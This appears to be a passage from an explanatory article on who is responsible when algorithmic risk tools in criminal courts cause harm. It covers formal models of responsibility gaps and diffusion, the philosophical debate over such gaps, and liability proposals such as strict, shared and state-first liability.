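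Jiang and Naumov then ask how hard it is to check a procedure when a compact formula describes it. Ruling out gaps means checking that, for every bad combination, there is someone with an option that works against every later choice. They prove that this chain of three conditions ("for every", "there is", "for every") makes the task as hard as any problem of that form, or "Π₃-complete". Ruling out diffusion needs a chain of only two and is "Π₂-complete". Surprisingly, ruling out both together is also Π₂-complete, so in this sense it is easier to confirm that exactly one person is always responsible than that at least one is. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast method can do any of these checks for every procedure. A court with three yes-or-no choices can list all eight combinations, but 30 such choices produce more than a billion.

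### Developer, administrator and judge

In a hypothetical case, three choices determine whether a harmless defendant is jailed. The developer sets correct or faulty weights. The administrator sets a high or low cut-off for recommending detention. The judge either follows the advice or releases the defendant regardless. The defendant goes to jail only if the weights are faulty, the cut-off is low and the judge follows the advice.

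When that happens, all three are responsible under Jiang and Naumov's definition, so responsibility is diffused but no gap remains. Correct weights would have kept the defendant out of jail whatever the others did. Even with the faulty weights, a high cut-off would have kept him out, and after both earlier choices the judge could still have released him.

The answer changes if the judge can also detain the defendant against the advice. Correct weights and a high cut-off then no longer guarantee the defendant's freedom, so the judge alone is responsible. Judge Rodriguez reasoned similarly when he dismissed June Rodgers's claim over the PSA. The model leaves out how strongly advice influences a judge, which the trials in Wisconsin and Utah measured.

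Both answers also assume that everyone knows all the earlier choices, which is unrealistic for a judge who sees only a score. A third condition, which is not in Jiang and Naumov's paper, fixes this by requiring that the person could reasonably have found out that the other option was needed. If the judge has the original two options, the result then depends on who could have detected the faulty weights.

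| Who could have detected the fault | Who is responsible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, administrator and judge | All three | Diffusion |
| Developer and administrator | Both of them | Diffusion |
| Developer only | Developer | One party answers |
| Nobody | Nobody | Gap |

A judge who could not reasonably have detected the error cannot be held responsible for it, but this creates a gap only if the same is true of everyone else. With OxRec's swapped formulas, the probation organisations can still be held responsible, because they had the code and could have compared it with the published formula. Not knowing excuses a party only if it could not reasonably have found out. Otherwise, each party could escape responsibility by not looking.

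Even with this addition, the definition identifies who could have prevented an outcome, which is different from who was at fault. In Jiang and Naumov's example, a driver brakes at a yellow light and is hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop. The driver counts as responsible, because driving on would have avoided the collision, and the lorry driver does not. A judge who releases someone with a 1% risk of reoffending would likewise be responsible for any crime that followed, since detention would have prevented it. Jiang and Naumov base their definition on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. They credit this principle to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, although he stated it in 1969 in order to reject it. The principle sets a minimum requirement for responsibility, but they treat meeting it as nearly enough to make someone responsible.

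### The case that there is no special gap

Andreas Matthias originally argued that nobody can control or predict a machine that learns, so nobody can be responsible for what it does. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies that responsibility doesn't require control at the moment of harm. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist has no control of the car, but knew of the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, an administrator who installs a risk tool knows that it will misjudge some defendants, though not which ones. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who believe responsibility gaps exist, agree that a manager can be culpable for knowingly putting an unpredictable system into use.

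This reply moves the blame from the individual error to the decision to adopt the tool, which works if that decision was careless. But if the court tested the tool properly and jails fewer harmless people with it than judges did without it, adopting it was right, and a harmless person who is still jailed has nobody to blame. The chapter itself accepts that a gap may exist when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

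Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any responsibility gap of its own. As Bleher and Braun summarise his view, people have always assigned responsibility in complicated situations and for things they don't directly control, such as the behaviour of their pets. This is a good reason to think that courts could hold someone liable, but a weaker reason to think that someone is at fault, since liability doesn't always require fault.

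Another version of the no-gap view starts from the attitudes people take to those who wrong them, such as resentment. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) argues that a detached, "objective" attitude towards AI is appropriate, and concludes that AI does not undermine the way we ascribe responsibility. This argument counts against blaming the computer, but it doesn't by itself show that some human deserves the blame.

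*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a case that is difficult for people who deny that responsibility gaps exist. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI with a better record is confident that it is benign. The radiologist has disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, so he defers to it and recommends no biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. A judge who thinks a defendant is safe to release, but defers to a more accurate tool, would be in the same position.

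Lang and colleagues reject two ways of denying that a responsibility gap remains. The first is that the radiologist met the standard of care, so there is no wrong for anyone to be responsible for. They reply that meeting a professional standard settles the matter only if the standard is morally good enough, which is part of the dispute. The second is that he chose to rely on the AI, so the wrong is his. His choice shows that he was one cause of the death, but that is not enough for him to bear all the blame. The argument for a gap is weaker for courts at present, because few judges have a tool as superior as the one in the example. A judge who had a strong reason to decide otherwise, which the tool did not take into account, should probably not have deferred to it.

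Some philosophers also ask why a gap would matter. In 2022 Peter Königs challenged those who worry about gaps to explain exactly when they occur and what is bad about them. The handbook chapter argues that the usual purposes of blame can be met in other ways, since a programmer can fix the fault without anyone being punished and a community can honour a victim with a funeral. A public correction and an apology might serve a similar purpose for a person wrongly jailed.

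Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that if people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller draw a comparison with bridges, which sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and accept this if the risk is as low as technology allows and falls fairly on everyone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the comparison because somebody must still decide what level of risk is tolerable, and they don't want to leave that to engineers. Their objection is even stronger in court, where a legislature should decide how many needless detentions are tolerable.

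The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they often mean different things by responsibility. The radiologist can owe the patient's family an explanation without deserving blame for the death. The case may therefore contain a gap in the sense that nobody is blameworthy, but not in the sense that nobody has to answer for the death.

### Whether the judge's office closes the gap

Judges must answer for their rulings because of their office, whether or not they did anything wrong. This seems to rule out a responsibility gap from the start, because someone always signs the order and owes the parties reasons. Cooper and colleagues accept that a society may designate people to answer for harm they did not directly cause, for example because of their position or their ability to explain the harm.

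Judicial office makes the judge answerable for a decision, but it doesn't ensure that the judge can explain it. A defendant learns nothing from a judge who can say only that the score was high. If an error in the score is later found, the judge should also be able to say what difference the correct score would have made. The Dutch judges who relied on OxRec can't do this because nobody has given them the corrected scores.

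Holding office does not make the judge culpable either. The handbook chapter links blame to the duties of a role, so that someone who fails in those duties is a candidate for punishment. A judge who read the file, questioned the advice and missed an undetectable fault has not failed in them. Treating this judge as guilty only because someone has to be found guilty would turn the office into a moral crumple zone.

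The judge's office also makes the judge responsible only for the judge's own choice. An appeal court can ask why the judge detained the defendant, but it usually has no way to question the person who set the tool's weights or cut-off. If everyone accepts that the judge alone is responsible, the developer and the administrator never have to explain their choices.

### Making one party answer for everything

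Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. That party, rather than the victim, then bears the cost even when the harm was bad luck. If the developer is liable, it has a strong reason to test the tool and warn courts about its limits. However, an administrator who never pays for mistakes has less reason to check the entries on the form.

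Strict liability can also give the developer a bad incentive. A developer that has to pay when a released defendant kills someone, but not when a harmless person spends months in jail, can save money by raising scores. Strict liability would therefore have to cover wrongful detention too. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a rich company may simply pay, and that liability does nothing about careless work until somebody can prove harm.

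Making the judge alone liable would be worse. Judges already have more to fear from a mistaken release than from a needless detention, and the developer and administrator would have little reason to improve the tool if they weren't liable for its errors.

### Sharing liability

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, propose that everyone involved in a complex technology should be liable unless they can prove that they owed no duty of care. They base liability on fault, the ability to prevent harm, or having benefited from the technology. This would help an injured person who can't inspect the system, because the parties who know how it works would have to produce the evidence.

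They also want the law to recognise partial responsibilities, such as a duty to report a problem without a duty to solve it. A researcher who noticed that a court's software didn't match the published formula would have to warn the court, even with no power to change the code. This would stop the researcher from treating local software as someone else's responsibility and the administrator from claiming not to have been warned.

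The way the parties divide the cost of harm affects whether any of them will prevent it, though. Suppose a software check costs €40,000 and would prevent an expected €100,000 of harm. A party that pays for all the harm will run the check. If three parties each pay a third, each saves only about €33,000 by running it, so none of them does, although together they would save €60,000 after paying for the check. Equal shares would therefore recreate the diffusion that the proposal is meant to end. A court could avoid this by charging the whole loss to the party that should have run the check, or by requiring all three to fund the check in advance.

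Custers and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may discourage innovation and leave details for courts to settle case by case. A small supplier might stop selling to courts if it could be held liable for an administrator's mistakes. Judges would presumably keep their immunity, so their share of the liability would fall on the state or the other parties.

### Having the state pay first

If the state pays first and then recovers the money from whoever made the error, the state takes over the search for that party. It has more power than a family to obtain code and records. As the buyer, it also gains a reason to test tools before using them and to insist on good contracts.

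The effect on everyone else depends on whether the state actually recovers the money. If it rarely does, suppliers and court offices can leave the bill to taxpayers. If it always tries to, they have a reason to be careful but also to hide mistakes. The state may also prefer not to look for errors. The Dutch ministry has already argued that nobody can reconstruct OxRec's effect on past advice, and it would have even less reason to try if every error it found led to a payment. An independent inspectorate should therefore decide which cases need review. Judges' incentives would change little, since they would not pay either way.

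### Accepting responsibility in advance

Lang and colleagues suggest that people can voluntarily take responsibility for harm they are not to blame for. In their plan, hospitals and clinicians explain the AI's advice to patients and answer for past harm, while programmers and their companies anticipate errors and prevent them from recurring. The reason is that all of them chose to use or sell a system they couldn't fully understand, knowing it would sometimes be wrong.

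The plan's proposers leave open whether it suits other fields, though they think it may work in organisations with clear structures, such as law enforcement. In a court, the developer would predict and correct errors, the administrator would explain the tool and contact the people affected, and the judge would explain the ruling. The argument from choice applies less well to judges, because a legislature or probation service has often decided that they should receive a score. A judge who publicly accepts fault might also seem to prejudge an appeal, so the court may have to apologise as an institution.

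This plan improves the other parties' incentives if each of them knows who has accepted which task, because nobody can then assume that somebody else is checking the code. But a voluntary promise is easy to break, and a supplier may accept only the least demanding tasks. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour a stricter standard called "tracing", which requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person in the chain understands the system's limits and recognises their own responsibility for what it does. A court could apply this by refusing to use a tool until a named person has accepted this role in writing and has the time and authority to carry it out.
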